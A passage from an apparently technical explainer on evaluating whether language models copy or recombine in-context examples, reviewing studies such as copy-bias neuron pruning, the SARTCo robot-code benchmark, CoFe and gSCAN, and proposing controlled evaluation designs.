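*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, the source of the vowel-counting task, used a simpler rule. It counted a wrong answer as copied if it matched the answer to any example in the prompt. The paper tested three small models, GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, on tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and most of their errors were copies by this rule.

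The rule does not account for outputs that match an example by chance. Such matches are a bigger problem for vowel counts than for plurals. Most words have only a few vowels, so a miscount will often equal the count for one of the examples. A model is very unlikely to produce the plural of another word in the prompt by accident.

The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for copying. They took vowel-counting prompts that had produced copied answers and raised each neuron's weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. At each step they measured the effect on the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the answers in the examples. They pruned the neurons with the largest effect by setting their weights to zero. They used a separate set of vowel-counting prompts to choose which layer to prune and how much of it, from 1% to 10%.

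Pruning reduced copying errors, and it also raised accuracy on most of the 18 other tasks they tried. The gains were often largest when the prompt had a single example:

| Accuracy with one example | Original model | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 6% | 19% | 8% |
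| GPT-2 Small, capital letters | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| Bloom-560M, antonyms | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Bloom-560M, capital letters | 76% | 81% | 76% |

Pruning random neurons as a control changed accuracy by at most 2 points in five of the six rows, so the choice of neurons mattered. The exception is GPT-2 Small on capital letters, where random pruning produced 10 of the 29 points of improvement. With four examples, that model got every capital letter right with or without pruning.

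The results are good evidence that these models had some mechanism that favoured copying across different tasks, but they don't show how often current models copy. The study included Llama-2 and Llama-3, which also improved, but the error counts come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Later work, such as *Contrast Matters*, has tracked copying during fine-tuning instead.

### Why correct answers reveal less

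A correct red washer fits recombination and a one-value edit equally well, so it is no evidence for either over the other.

Errors can distinguish copying from random mistakes. A model that copies the whole line will always answer "yellow", while a model that picks a wrong colour at random will do so a third of the time. Each yellow error therefore triples the odds of copying relative to random mistakes. A green error counts heavily against copying, since a model that only copies would never produce it.

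Good models make few errors, so an evaluator may have only one error to interpret in 100 items. Even a clear pattern in the errors may not describe what the model did on the other items, because it might recombine properties on easy items and copy when an instruction is confusing. Evaluators can learn more from correct answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the correct line and the copied line, or by scoring several related items together.

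### Scoring families of variants

A family is a group of closely related items, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. Suppose each family has four instructions with their own prompts. Three of the instructions differ from their nearest example in one property, like the red washer, and one differs in two, like the red screw. Two of the idealised models from earlier would score as follows:

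| Model | Single answers right | Families fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Always changes one value | 75% | 0% |
| Recombines, with random mistakes on 5% of answers | 95% | 81% |

Both these models scored 95% on the earlier test of 100 instructions because only five of its items needed more than one change. Their family scores differ because every family contains an item that needs more than one change.

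*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96–98% of answers right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

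Part of a drop like this follows from arithmetic. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it only used original questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. And 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which plays no part in writing code from text. So the result shows that even the best models available in November 2026 can be inconsistent despite scoring 97%, but it doesn't show that current models copy.

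The variants also have to change what is requested, not only the wording. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that ReliabilityBench, a 2024 benchmark, has 401 questions with 27 versions of the prompt for each. Rewording a question can show whether a model depends on particular phrasing. But 27 ways of asking for a red washer wouldn't catch a model that copies the yellow-washer line and changes one value, because that edit gives the right answer every time, so the set of variants also needs a request for a different part, such as a red screw.

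## The block-building test for robot code

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works next to people on an assembly line, and reprogramming one usually takes an expert. Kranti and colleagues, whose board the red washer comes from, wanted to know whether a language model could write the program from a worker's instructions. They built a dataset called SARTCo (Spatial Arrangement and Reconstruction Tasks for Cobots) and used part of it to check whether models copy the examples in the prompt or generalise from them. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and CodeLlama-34B, which date from 2023 or early 2024, so the scores are out of date. The design is still instructive because two of the models got a perfect score, yet we can learn very little from it about how they used the examples.

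### Boards and stacking rules

Most items in the dataset are larger than a single red washer. Washers, nuts and screws each take up one cell, and a bridge takes up two, either horizontally or vertically. Every component comes in red, green, blue and yellow. Components can be stacked.

A simulator runs the code and stops with an error if a placement breaks one of its rules. Nothing can go on top of a screw. A bridge that rests on other components needs support of the same height under both ends, and it can't be on the third level or higher. The simulator also rejects some stacks that repeat a component type, and anything that sticks out over the edge of the board.

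Kranti and colleagues call a connected arrangement of components an object and name it by its components' initials, so "bwb" is a bridge, a washer and another bridge. One such object has a green vertical bridge in the 7th row, 3rd column, a yellow washer in the next cell to the right, and a red horizontal bridge across the top of both:

```
put(board, 'bridge-v', 'green', 6, 2)
put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 6, 3)
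put(board, 'bridge-h', 'red', 6, 2)
```

The red bridge has to come last, because it needs the other two components underneath it.

A simple board holds one object. A regular board repeats an object in a pattern, for instance along the diagonal or in all four corners. To make the boards, the researchers wrote a small set of program templates and filled them with all the possible components, colours and locations, which gave 355,284 boards. They then drew random samples:

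| Board category | Possible boards | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 152,352 | 1,072 | 130 | 130 |
| Regular, one-cell object | 45,984 | 1,168 | 130 | 130 |
| Regular, larger object | 156,948 | 2,944 | 130 | 130 |

In this study, the training boards only supplied examples for the prompts. The researchers didn't change the models' weights.

### The prompt and its five examples

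Each prompt starts with a line about the model's role and a description of the board, including that rows and columns count from 0 and that the top-left and top-right corners are at 0, 0 and 0, 7. The prompt then gives the definition of `put`, with the names and types of its arguments, and the labels that the answer must use. It ends with five examples, a reminder to output only executable code, and the test instruction.

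For each test item, Kranti and colleagues picked five examples at random from the training boards that met a condition. They write in the main text that the examples do not share "combinations of component types, and locations" with the test instruction, and in the appendix that they do not share its "component combination". Neither description mentions colour.

The two descriptions probably amount to the same thing. The instruction templates keep names such as "bwb" in a field called `combo_name`, so a component combination is most likely the list of types in an object. Locations need no separate rule, because every training object is in the top-left quarter of the board and every test object is in the bottom half. This applies to simple boards, since the patterns on regular boards spread across the grid. On that reading, the examples for a simple board have the following relation to the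 test item:

| Property of the test item | Do the examples show it? |
|---|---|
| The full list of component types | Never |
| A single component type | Usually, by chance |
| A colour | Usually, by chance |
| A type together with its colour | Sometimes, by chance |
| The row | Never (examples use rows 1–4, tests use rows 5–8) |
| The column | Possibly in the bottom-left quarter, never in the bottom-right |

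So this is neither the weak test nor the strict test. It fails the coverage condition, because the rows in the test are new values. An example can also share both type and colour with a component in the test item. If each of the five examples has three components, and all types and colours are equally common, a yellow washer will appear in the examples about 54% of the time. When it does, a model can copy `'washer', 'yellow'` and work out only the two numbers.

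Because the examples are all in one quarter of the board, a model that copies a row number from an example will always build in the wrong half, so it can't pass by copying a location. This also makes a wrong row harder to interpret, since the model may be able to combine familiar values but not extend the counting rule to rows 5–8. Expecting it to extend the rule seems reasonable, though, because the description of the board covers all eight rows.

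### Scores for lines, functions and loops

The researchers call their test for copying "property compositionality". The model reads instructions for a simple board and writes the `put` lines. In harder tasks, it writes a reusable function for an object or a loop that repeats the object across the board. Templates produced one set of instructions, and an annotator wrote another in ordinary English. These are the execution success scores:

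| Task | Instructions | CodeLlama-34B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `put` lines | Template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `put` lines inside a function | Template | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Compact function | Template | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Compact function | Human | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Loops, one-cell object | Template | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Loops, one-cell object | Human | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
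| Loops, larger object | Template | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loops, larger object | Human | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The first row is the only result for property compositionality, and it covers just template instructions. Kranti and colleagues list eight CodeLlama failures on this task: three syntax errors, three wrong locations and two wrong component types. Eight failures on 130 boards would give a score of 0.94, not the reported 0.97. On every other task with template instructions, the number of failures matches the score to within a point, assuming 130 boards. The extra failures may come from counting individual placements rather than boards, because the dataset also has versions of the instructions that describe one component per turn. The researchers don't explain the difference.

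Up to five of the eight errors could be copies of an example. A copied location would be in the top-left quarter, so the wrong locations would have been easy to check for copying, but the error list doesn't include their coordinates.

The compact function is much harder. For the "bwb" object, it could look like this:

```
def bwb(board, colors, x, y):
    parts = [('bridge-v', 0, 0), ('washer', 0, 1), ('bridge-h', 0, 0)]
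    for (part, down, right), color in zip(parts, colors):
        put(board, part, color, x + down, y + right)

bwb(board, ['green', 'yellow', 'red'], 6, 2)
```

The two numbers after each component type are its row and column offsets from the starting cell. They put the washer one column to the right and both bridges in the starting cell itself. The instruction gives only absolute positions, so the model has to calculate the offsets. GPT-4 failed on 57 boards, and on 34 of them the simulator stopped because a bridge didn't have level support, which can easily happen when an offset is wrong.

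Copying could explain some of these failures. The 68 objects in the dataset come from 18 templates, almost four per template. If the objects are evenly spread, about a fifth of random prompts contain one with the same template as the test item, and the model can copy that object's offsets and change the names. In the other prompts, offsets copied from a different layout would often leave a bridge without support. The researchers didn't compare the wrong offsets with those in the examples, so this is a guess.

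GPT-4's perfect score on loops for one-cell objects is less impressive than it looks, because all of those boards come from five patterns and the selection rule, as Kranti and colleagues describe it, doesn't exclude examples with the same pattern. If all the patterns are equally common, about two-thirds of prompts contain the required loop, and the model only has to change the object's name and colours. Larger objects need gaps that depend on their size, so copying a loop is more likely to go wrong, and all three models did badly on them. But 92 of Claude 3 Opus's 117 failures on larger objects were syntax errors.

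With template instructions, a model can also copy more easily from the instruction itself. For regular boards, these instructions end with a bracketed list of the colours in the order the code needs. The annotator instead described the components one by one, for example giving the colour of the upper bridge, then the lower one, then the vertical one. GPT-4 made one colour error on the 260 regular boards with template instructions and 108 on the 260 with human-written ones. This strongly suggests that it relied on the ready-made list, although some of the annotator's instructions were probably unclear or wrong.

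### Scores without any examples

Kranti and colleagues ran the `put`-line task with zero to ten examples to decide how many to use. They tested six open models on the validation boards, whose objects are in the top-right quarter, so only the columns are new.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
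| CodeLlama-34B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| StabilityAI-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CodeLlama-34B got every board right with no examples, using only the description of the board, the definition of `put` and what it already knew about Python. When it also scores 1.00 with five examples, it may be recombining them, learning one small thing from them or ignoring them, so the test can't show what this model learned from examples. The score does show that five unrelated examples rarely mislead it, which counts against the crudest sort of copying.

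There are no zero-shot scores for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but they probably don't need examples for something CodeLlama-34B could do without them. Their perfect scores on the test boards are therefore probably just as uninformative.

One example raised the 7B model's score from 0.53 to 0.90, or about 48 more boards out of 130. That example can't have contained the answer, because its object was in another quarter of the board and had different component types. A single example also can't cover all the values in a test item, so recombining values from the examples is a poor explanation for most of the gain. The model more likely learned a convention from the example.

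One such convention is the format of the answer, since a program with an explanation attached won't run. Kranti and colleagues found that format mattered by removing parts of the prompt for a harder task, in which CodeLlama-34B had to write functions. With five examples, the model scored 0.41 on the full prompt, 0.39 without the description of the board, and 0.30 without the final reminder to output only executable code.

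Another possible explanation is that the model confuses the order of the coordinates. In the board description, columns align with the x-axis, which might lead a model to use x for the column number. But the description also puts the top-right corner at x = 0 and y = 7, which only makes sense if x is the row. A model that made this mistake would swap the two numbers, and almost any example would correct it. Sorting the 7B model's zero-shot errors into broken code, swapped coordinates and other wrong values would show which explanation is right.

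Further examples raised the 7B model's score from 0.90 to 0.98. Recombination may have contributed, but the whole rise is only about ten boards. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* likewise traced much of the benefit of examples to the format and the kind of task they show.

Examples matter much more when the model has to put the `put` lines inside a function. CodeLlama-7B scored 0.01 on this task with no examples and 0.80 with one, and CodeLlama-34B rose from 0.75 to 0.99 with five. These gains are clear evidence that the models used the examples, but weaker evidence of recombination, because every example has the same general layout and the correct answer also uses that layout.

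The corresponding figures for compact functions are probably unreliable. The zero-shot scores for the CodeLlama models are identical to those for the easier functions, and most of the Mistral scores are identical to those for `put` lines.

### Are the scores a lower bound?

Kranti and colleagues argue that their results give a lower bound on performance because their test excludes the examples most closely related to the new instruction. In practice, nobody controls which examples end up in the prompt, so some will resemble the instruction, and they say such examples are "not necessarily detrimental". They therefore expect models to do at least as well in real use.

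The conclusion that the scores are a lower bound needs a stronger premise, that similar examples never hurt performance, or at least help as often as they hurt. This is quite plausible for a model that recombines, because a similar example is just another illustration of the rule. But a model that copies may do worse with similar examples, because a yellow washer in the right cell can lead it to answer "yellow". So whether the scores are a lower bound depends on whether the model copies, which is what the researchers set out to test.

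In the researchers' own results, extra examples sometimes lowered the score. CodeLlama-34B fell from 1.00 to 0.95 on `put` lines when the prompt had one example instead of none. If the score counts boards, the model failed on six or seven boards that it had got right with no example. The drop was much larger on loops for one-cell objects, where the same model scored 0.01 with no examples, 0.89 with one and 0.63 with two. The researchers don't say why the second example lowered the score so much.

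Those drops don't settle the question, because the researchers didn't vary how similar the examples were to the test item. *Z-ICL* did vary this, but the harm it found came from similar examples with wrong labels, whereas the yellow washer would come with correct code.

The claim is also too strong when applied to a perfect score. A lower bound of 1.00 would mean GPT-4 never makes a mistake on this task, whatever examples it sees. Even if the claim held for the choice of examples, it wouldn't extend to the wording of the instructions, since human-written instructions lowered scores on almost every task where the researchers tried them.

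### Fine-tuning on template instructions

Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, looked more closely at the gap between template instructions and human-written ones. They fine-tuned six open models on 1,072 simple and 1,168 regular boards with template instructions, and then tested them on instructions that people had written. For simple boards, the model had to write a compact function and call it. For regular boards, the prompt supplied the function and the model only had to write the loop. The table gives the results for the three strongest open models, along with two commercial models that the researchers did not fine-tune:

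| Execution success on human-written instructions | Simple, before | Simple, after | Regular, before | Regular, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Human annotator | 0.98 | – | 0.76 | – |

In a May 2025 preprint, Kranti and colleagues reported that Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.78 on simple boards, but only from 0.07 to 0.15 on regular ones. For the published version, they trained for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one and changed other settings. Relative performance on simple and regular boards evidently depends a lot on the training set-up.

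The human score comes from one annotator, who read another person's instructions and rebuilt the 260 boards in about 30 hours. The annotator failed on 24% of the regular boards, so some of those instructions were probably hard to follow or wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, the target has a green screw but the instruction calls for a blue one, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would get no credit.

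With template instructions, all three fine-tuned models in the table scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so they had learned to write the code, and the drop on human-written instructions came from the wording. The drop was larger on regular boards, where the human wording was also further from the templates. Kranti and colleagues measured a median BLEU overlap of 0.36 for simple boards and 0.02 for regular ones. Regular boards were also harder for the human annotator, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of board.

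The training boards include every object in the dataset, so this experiment doesn't hold out combinations of components. The test changes the wording and, for simple boards, the part of the board where the object goes. One example suggests that the change in position may matter. Asked to build an object in the bottom-left corner, Llama-3.3-70B started it in the second row from the top, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started it in the top-left corner. Both positions are in the quarter of the board that the training objects occupied. But this is only one item, and the researchers don't say whether the models gave these answers before or after fine-tuning.

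Part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B broke the format on at least 95% of boards of each type, and afterwards it never did. Llama-3.3-70B broke it on 72% of regular boards before fine-tuning and 6% after. But on simple boards it had followed the format from the start, so its rise from 0.11 to 0.69 there must reflect better code.

The researchers also added examples to the prompts of the fine-tuned models. This raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 0.68 to 0.82 on simple boards and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.51 on regular ones. The small drop could be noise, but the examples did not reliably help here either.

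The commercial models improved a great deal after the first study. On simple boards with human-written instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.17 and Claude 3 Opus 0.43 in that study, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude 4 Sonnet later. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of even those two, so they may have closed the remaining gap to the human annotator.

### Reusing a structure in a new place

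A function such as `bwb` is only useful if the robot can build the same object again somewhere else. In *COCORELI*, Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related construction task with a 16×16×16 grid and nine types of part. Each system first built nine structures from instructions. It then had to rebuild them in a new context, for example at another location, without being given the steps again. A copy counted as correct if all its parts had the same relative positions as in the original.

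COCORELI is the researchers' own system. It uses a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to turn each instruction into a structured record. Ordinary program code then checks the record and places the parts. To learn a new structure, the system stores a graph of the parts and their spatial relations, without colours or absolute positions. To build the structure again, the system fills in new colours and positions.

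COCORELI rebuilt all nine structures. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the earlier instructions in their prompts, each rebuilt seven and failed on the two most complex. A fourth system, in which Llama-3-70B wrote a Python function for each structure, rebuilt five.

Bhar and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 workflows from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require calls to online services. Given a worked example, a system had to produce the same calls with new arguments. COCORELI reproduced all of the expected calls correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced only 27%. The researchers caution that this doesn't show COCORELI is better at reasoning, because Claude had to infer the pattern and write out the calls itself, whereas COCORELI only had to parse the example and leave the rest to fixed code.

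In both tests, the right approach is to copy the structure and change a few values, as in editing the yellow-washer line, but with a much larger original. Success shows that a system can track what should stay the same and what should change, but it doesn't require combining information from different examples.

Another of their experiments, designed to test whether systems detect missing information, is more relevant to copying. They left details such as a part's colour out of the instruction and recorded how often each system made up a value instead of leaving it blank. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made up a colour about 2% of the time when the instruction described one part, and about 46% of the time when it described two. The models may have given one part the other's colour, which would be a form of copying from within the instruction. Bhar and colleagues don't report which colours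 the models made up, but anyone with the outputs could check whether the two parts' colours match.

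## Experiments that change the examples and keep the test fixed

Kranti and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt and concluded that five gave the best results across their models. To learn what the examples contribute, an evaluator can also vary their content and keep everything else, including the test items, the same. The items are equally hard each time, so a consistent change in the score must come from the prompt.

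Four kinds of prompt are useful. For a red washer in region A, they would look like this:

| Condition | What the examples show |
|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing (the prompt has only the task description) |
| Unrelated examples | Blue nuts and green screws in other regions |
| Covering examples | A washer, a red component and a component in region A, but no two of these together |
| Examples with the combination | A red washer in region A |

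The score without examples is the zero-shot baseline. The last condition gives a rough ceiling, because the model only has to find the answer and repeat it. These invented scores show how an evaluator might read some common patterns:

| None | Unrelated | Covering | With the combination | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 97% | The model doesn't need the examples |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 95% | The examples mainly teach the answer format |
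| 10% | 15% | 90% | 95% | The model uses values from separate examples |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 95% | The model has to see the combination itself |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 95% | Most examples get in the way |

The third row is the best evidence for recombination. The fourth suggests copying, but the covering examples may not determine the answer, as in the three-example prompt with invented symbols. Checking that a person could solve the item from the examples would help rule this out before attributing the failure to the model.

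### What else changes with the examples

Adding examples to a prompt changes more than the information it gives about the task. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that three examples clearly lowered scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning, but raised them for most models on question answering and summarisation. The reasoning scores probably fell because the reasoning examples gave only final answers, so the models stopped writing out their working.

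Something similar may explain a result in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026). On a classification task, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.91 with no examples, 0.64 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. The paper attributes the drop to the examples prompting longer answers, which included irrelevant text along with the right label. If so, the drop reflects the form of the answers more than whether the model understood the task.

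Strong models may also gain little from examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that improved worked examples helped little or not at all on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with a prompt that had no examples. In one set-up, however, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with six of the improved examples.

Comparing unrelated examples with covering examples is usually more informative than comparing with the zero-shot baseline, because both prompts can have the same format, length and number of examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a careful design worth following in other respects. It uses the same instruction template with 0 to 32 examples, draws ten fixed sets of examples for each nonzero number, and uses each set for all the test items. It also balances the labels in the sets where possible, so that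 a model can't gain just by learning which answer is most common. The spread of scores across the ten sets shows how much the results depend on which examples were drawn, although it also includes some randomness in the model's outputs. A strict test can't copy this design exactly, because a set of examples that covers one held-out combination won't cover most of the others.

Since the test items stay the same, the evaluator can also compare results item by item. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) does this for a model that controls a simulated robot arm and takes 20 demonstrations as its examples. Replacing a task's own demonstrations with those of another task reduced success from 26.2% to 0.6% over 160 paired attempts. The robot succeeded only with the right demonstrations in 41 pairs, and only with the wrong ones in none. If the swap made no difference, each of those 41 pairs would be equally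 likely to favor either set, and the chance of all 41 favoring the right demonstrations would be about one in two trillion.

That rules out chance, but a demonstration of the wrong task isn't a neutral baseline. The robot may have lacked useful information, or it may have tried to do the demonstrated task. Unrelated examples for the board should therefore be other placements with `put`, not solutions to a different problem.

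### CoFe: ten examples for each sentence

*How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) turns COGS, the sentence-to-formula task, into a test of in-context learning called CoFe. It has 4,785 test sentences, and each prompt contains ten examples from a bank of 24,155. The examples must contain all the words in the test sentence but not the combination being tested, which makes CoFe essentially the weak test.

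For instance, the examples might translate "shark" on its own as `SHARK` and "A girl drew the boy" as `DRAW ( GIRL , BOY , NONE )`. The model then has to translate "The shark drew a boy".

An and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation, all long out of date. They compared random examples that satisfied the two rules with examples whose grammatical structure also resembled the test item's. These are the results for code-davinci-002, the best of the six, next to those of a much smaller model, GPT2-Large, that they had fine-tuned on the whole bank:

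| What is new in the test sentence | Words covered | Words covered, similar structure | Fine-tuned GPT2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noun in a new grammatical role | 92.2% | 99.8% | 93.6% |
| A verb in a new sentence structure | 77.1% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| A phrase such as "in a room" attached to the subject | 60.8% | 65.3% | 14.0% |
| A longer chain of "that" clauses | 62.1% | 87.0% | 5.4% |
| Deeper nesting of phrases such as "in a house" | 12.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
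| Average | 60.9% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

Structurally similar examples raised the average score of each of the six models by 15 to 22 points. The choice of examples could also change which of two models scored higher. On nouns in new roles, the original 175-billion-parameter davinci scored 24 points below GPT2-Large with random covering examples and 4 points above it with structurally similar ones.

To choose the examples, a program gave each candidate a score:

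score = 100 × (words shared) + (structures shared) − w × (depth of the example)

It calculated this for both the sentence and its formula, added the two and picked the best candidates one at a time. The large weight on words ensured that coverage came first. An and colleagues set w to 0 in the similarity experiments. In the complexity experiments, they set it to 0.01 to favour simple examples or −0.01 to favour complicated ones. To test diversity, they stopped counting structures that an earlier pick had covered.

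Diversity and simplicity mattered much less than similarity. Both helped with phrases attached to the subject, where simple examples beat complicated ones by about 10 points, but neither had much effect on longer chains or deeper nesting. This is unsurprising, because the test sentences went up to 13 levels deep and no example in the bank went beyond 3. The order of the examples changed average scores by at most 1.5 points.

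The gain from similar structure could just as well come from easier copying as from better recombination. In the shark example, the model can take the formula for "A girl drew the boy" and replace `GIRL` with `SHARK`. A small edit of this sort is often enough for the two kinds of item that code-davinci-002 almost solved. An and colleagues make a related point, that the harder categories require "more creation than imitation". The selection program also used the correct formula for the test sentence, which a real user wouldn't have, so the scores with similar structure don't show how well the model would do in ordinary use.

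One of two difficulties CoFe left open was that the models still needed examples with English grammar similar to the test sentence's, despite all the English in their training data. When An and colleagues matched only the formulas, scores fell in all five categories.

The other was made-up words. In the standard task, the formula uses the English words in capitals, so a model can copy `CAT` from the sentence. When An and colleagues replaced each output word with random letters, such as `MXR` for `CAT`, accuracy fell by roughly 30 points in the three models they compared. The models also made more mistakes in the brackets and commas, which hadn't changed. A system that handled structure and vocabulary separately shouldn't make those extra mistakes, so this is fairly good evidence that these models didn't fully separate the two.

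### Examples written for each gSCAN command

In gSCAN, the right moves depend on where the objects are on the grid as well as on the command, so an example from another grid may not help much. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2024), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, instead generated new examples for each test item. Their system, DemoGen, many times over hides about 20% of the words in the command and has a small language model fill the gaps, then keeps the 16 most plausible new commands. A second network writes the moves for each command on the test item's own grid.

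Spilsbury and colleagues trained the network that solves the test item from random weights on gSCAN, rather than starting with a pretrained language model. Its input always included examples. During training, they repeatedly shuffled the symbols for the moves, so that "walk" might stand for a left turn in one item and a push in the next. The network therefore had to infer each symbol's meaning from the examples.

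The most interesting test was the held-out pair of "pull" and "while spinning", where Ruis and colleagues' network had scored 22.7%:

| Examples in the input | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Random commands on the same grid | 15% |
| Well-chosen commands on other grids | 0% |
| Retrieved to cover the words of the command | 56% |
| Retrieved for similar moves | 17% |
| Generated by DemoGen | 80% |
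| Well-chosen commands on the same grid | 86% |

The last row is an upper bound because Spilsbury and colleagues picked its examples with knowledge of the task, and some may have come from the test set.

The networks in these rows seem to have trained with different kinds of examples too, so the rows don't differ only in the examples given at test time. A second experiment controls for this by removing certain examples from DemoGen's prompts only at test time. Success fell from 80% to 67% without the examples about the target object, to 30% without those that contained the adverb, and to 21% without those that contained the verb, which is about the same as with no examples at all. Removing examples may also have shortened the prompts, but length is unlikely to be the main reason for the drops, because the network still succeeded about 40% of the time with four examples or fewer.

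Two further comparisons indicate that the network used the examples in its input. When the symbols were not shuffled during training, its success rate was only 18%. An ordinary transformer fine-tuned on DemoGen's examples, instead of being given them in the input, succeeded 22% of the time. The network did well even though only 56% of the generated examples for this test were both valid and correct.

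However, the network may not have combined "pull" with "while spinning". DemoGen's examples for "spin and pull a small yellow cylinder" include "spin and push a small yellow cylinder". The moves for the push command already have four left turns before each step, so the network could copy them, replace the push with a pull and adjust the number of repeats. The network also did poorly where the output pattern was rare in training. On targets to the south-west, it reached 3% with generated examples and 50% with well-chosen ones.

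### When simple examples lower the score

Liu and colleagues found that examples of two simple tasks made models worse at a task that combines them. They used signs such as an asterisk and a hash to stand for familiar operations on words, and tested nine combined tasks on 12 open models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with up to ten examples of the combined task, in random order. The test items were always combined ones.

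Adding examples of the combined task raised accuracy, as expected, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average when the number of examples for each simple task rose from 2 to 30. One of the DeepSeek models was hardly affected overall, because it had already reached its best accuracy on some of the easier tasks.

The wrong answers suggest why. When a combined item asked for opposites and then a swap, adding examples of opposites made the models more likely to give the opposites and leave out the swap. They behaved as if they picked an example to follow, usually one of the most common kind. They seem to have picked mainly by the signs, because adding simple examples made little difference when Liu and colleagues replaced the signs in the combined examples and the test item with unrelated ones.

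They also compared the attention outputs in three middle layers of Mistral-7B for 100 simple items and 100 combined ones. The outputs for a simple and a combined item were about as similar as those for two items of the same kind, so the model apparently didn't distinguish them. On another combined task, where accuracy was high, the outputs for the two kinds of item were much less alike. The models also gave somewhat more attention to the combined examples than to the simple ones, but the amounts were comparable. This fits the explanation from the wrong answers, but it is only a correlation, and the detailed comparison covers only one model.

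It didn't reliably help to show the intermediate step in the combined examples, as in "Rich Humble", "Poor Proud", "Proud Poor". A model would often write two steps but apply both operations in the second, undoing the first step. Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps in every example and marked the missing ones with question marks. An example of the opposites task became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???". With 30 examples of each simple task and 2 of the combined task, the average accuracy of the 12 models was 64% with plain examples, 67% with intermediate steps and 73% with labelled steps. Eleven of the 12 models did better with labelled steps than with plain examples.

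A theoretical argument in the same paper leads to a similar conclusion. A learner that doesn't distinguish between examples from different tasks will make large errors on some combinations, because it treats examples of a single step as examples of the whole combination. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of steps if the learner doesn't use the steps, but only with the logarithm of that number if it is given the intermediate results and told which step each example illustrates.

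So these models often had the skills but failed to identify where each one applied. The original prompts were therefore a slightly harsh test of recombination, because the model had to infer what the labels state outright. This is less of a problem on the robot's board, because every example fills the same slots of `put`. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models of 2025, such as GPT-5, and models have improved a lot since then.

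### One example at the right length

Coverage can concern the size of a problem as well as its parts. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BDH-CQ*, using a 150-million-parameter model that solves visual puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ is a specialised system trained on such puzzles rather than a language model, so its scores can't be applied to models that write code, but the experiment illustrates the method very clearly.

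In one puzzle, the model had to sort coloured bars by height. Engdahl and colleagues kept 24 test grids byte-for-byte identical and changed the examples. The examples in the "short" prompts had at most three or four bars, while one example in each "supported" prompt had eight, like the test. They did the same for a puzzle about frames nested five deep.

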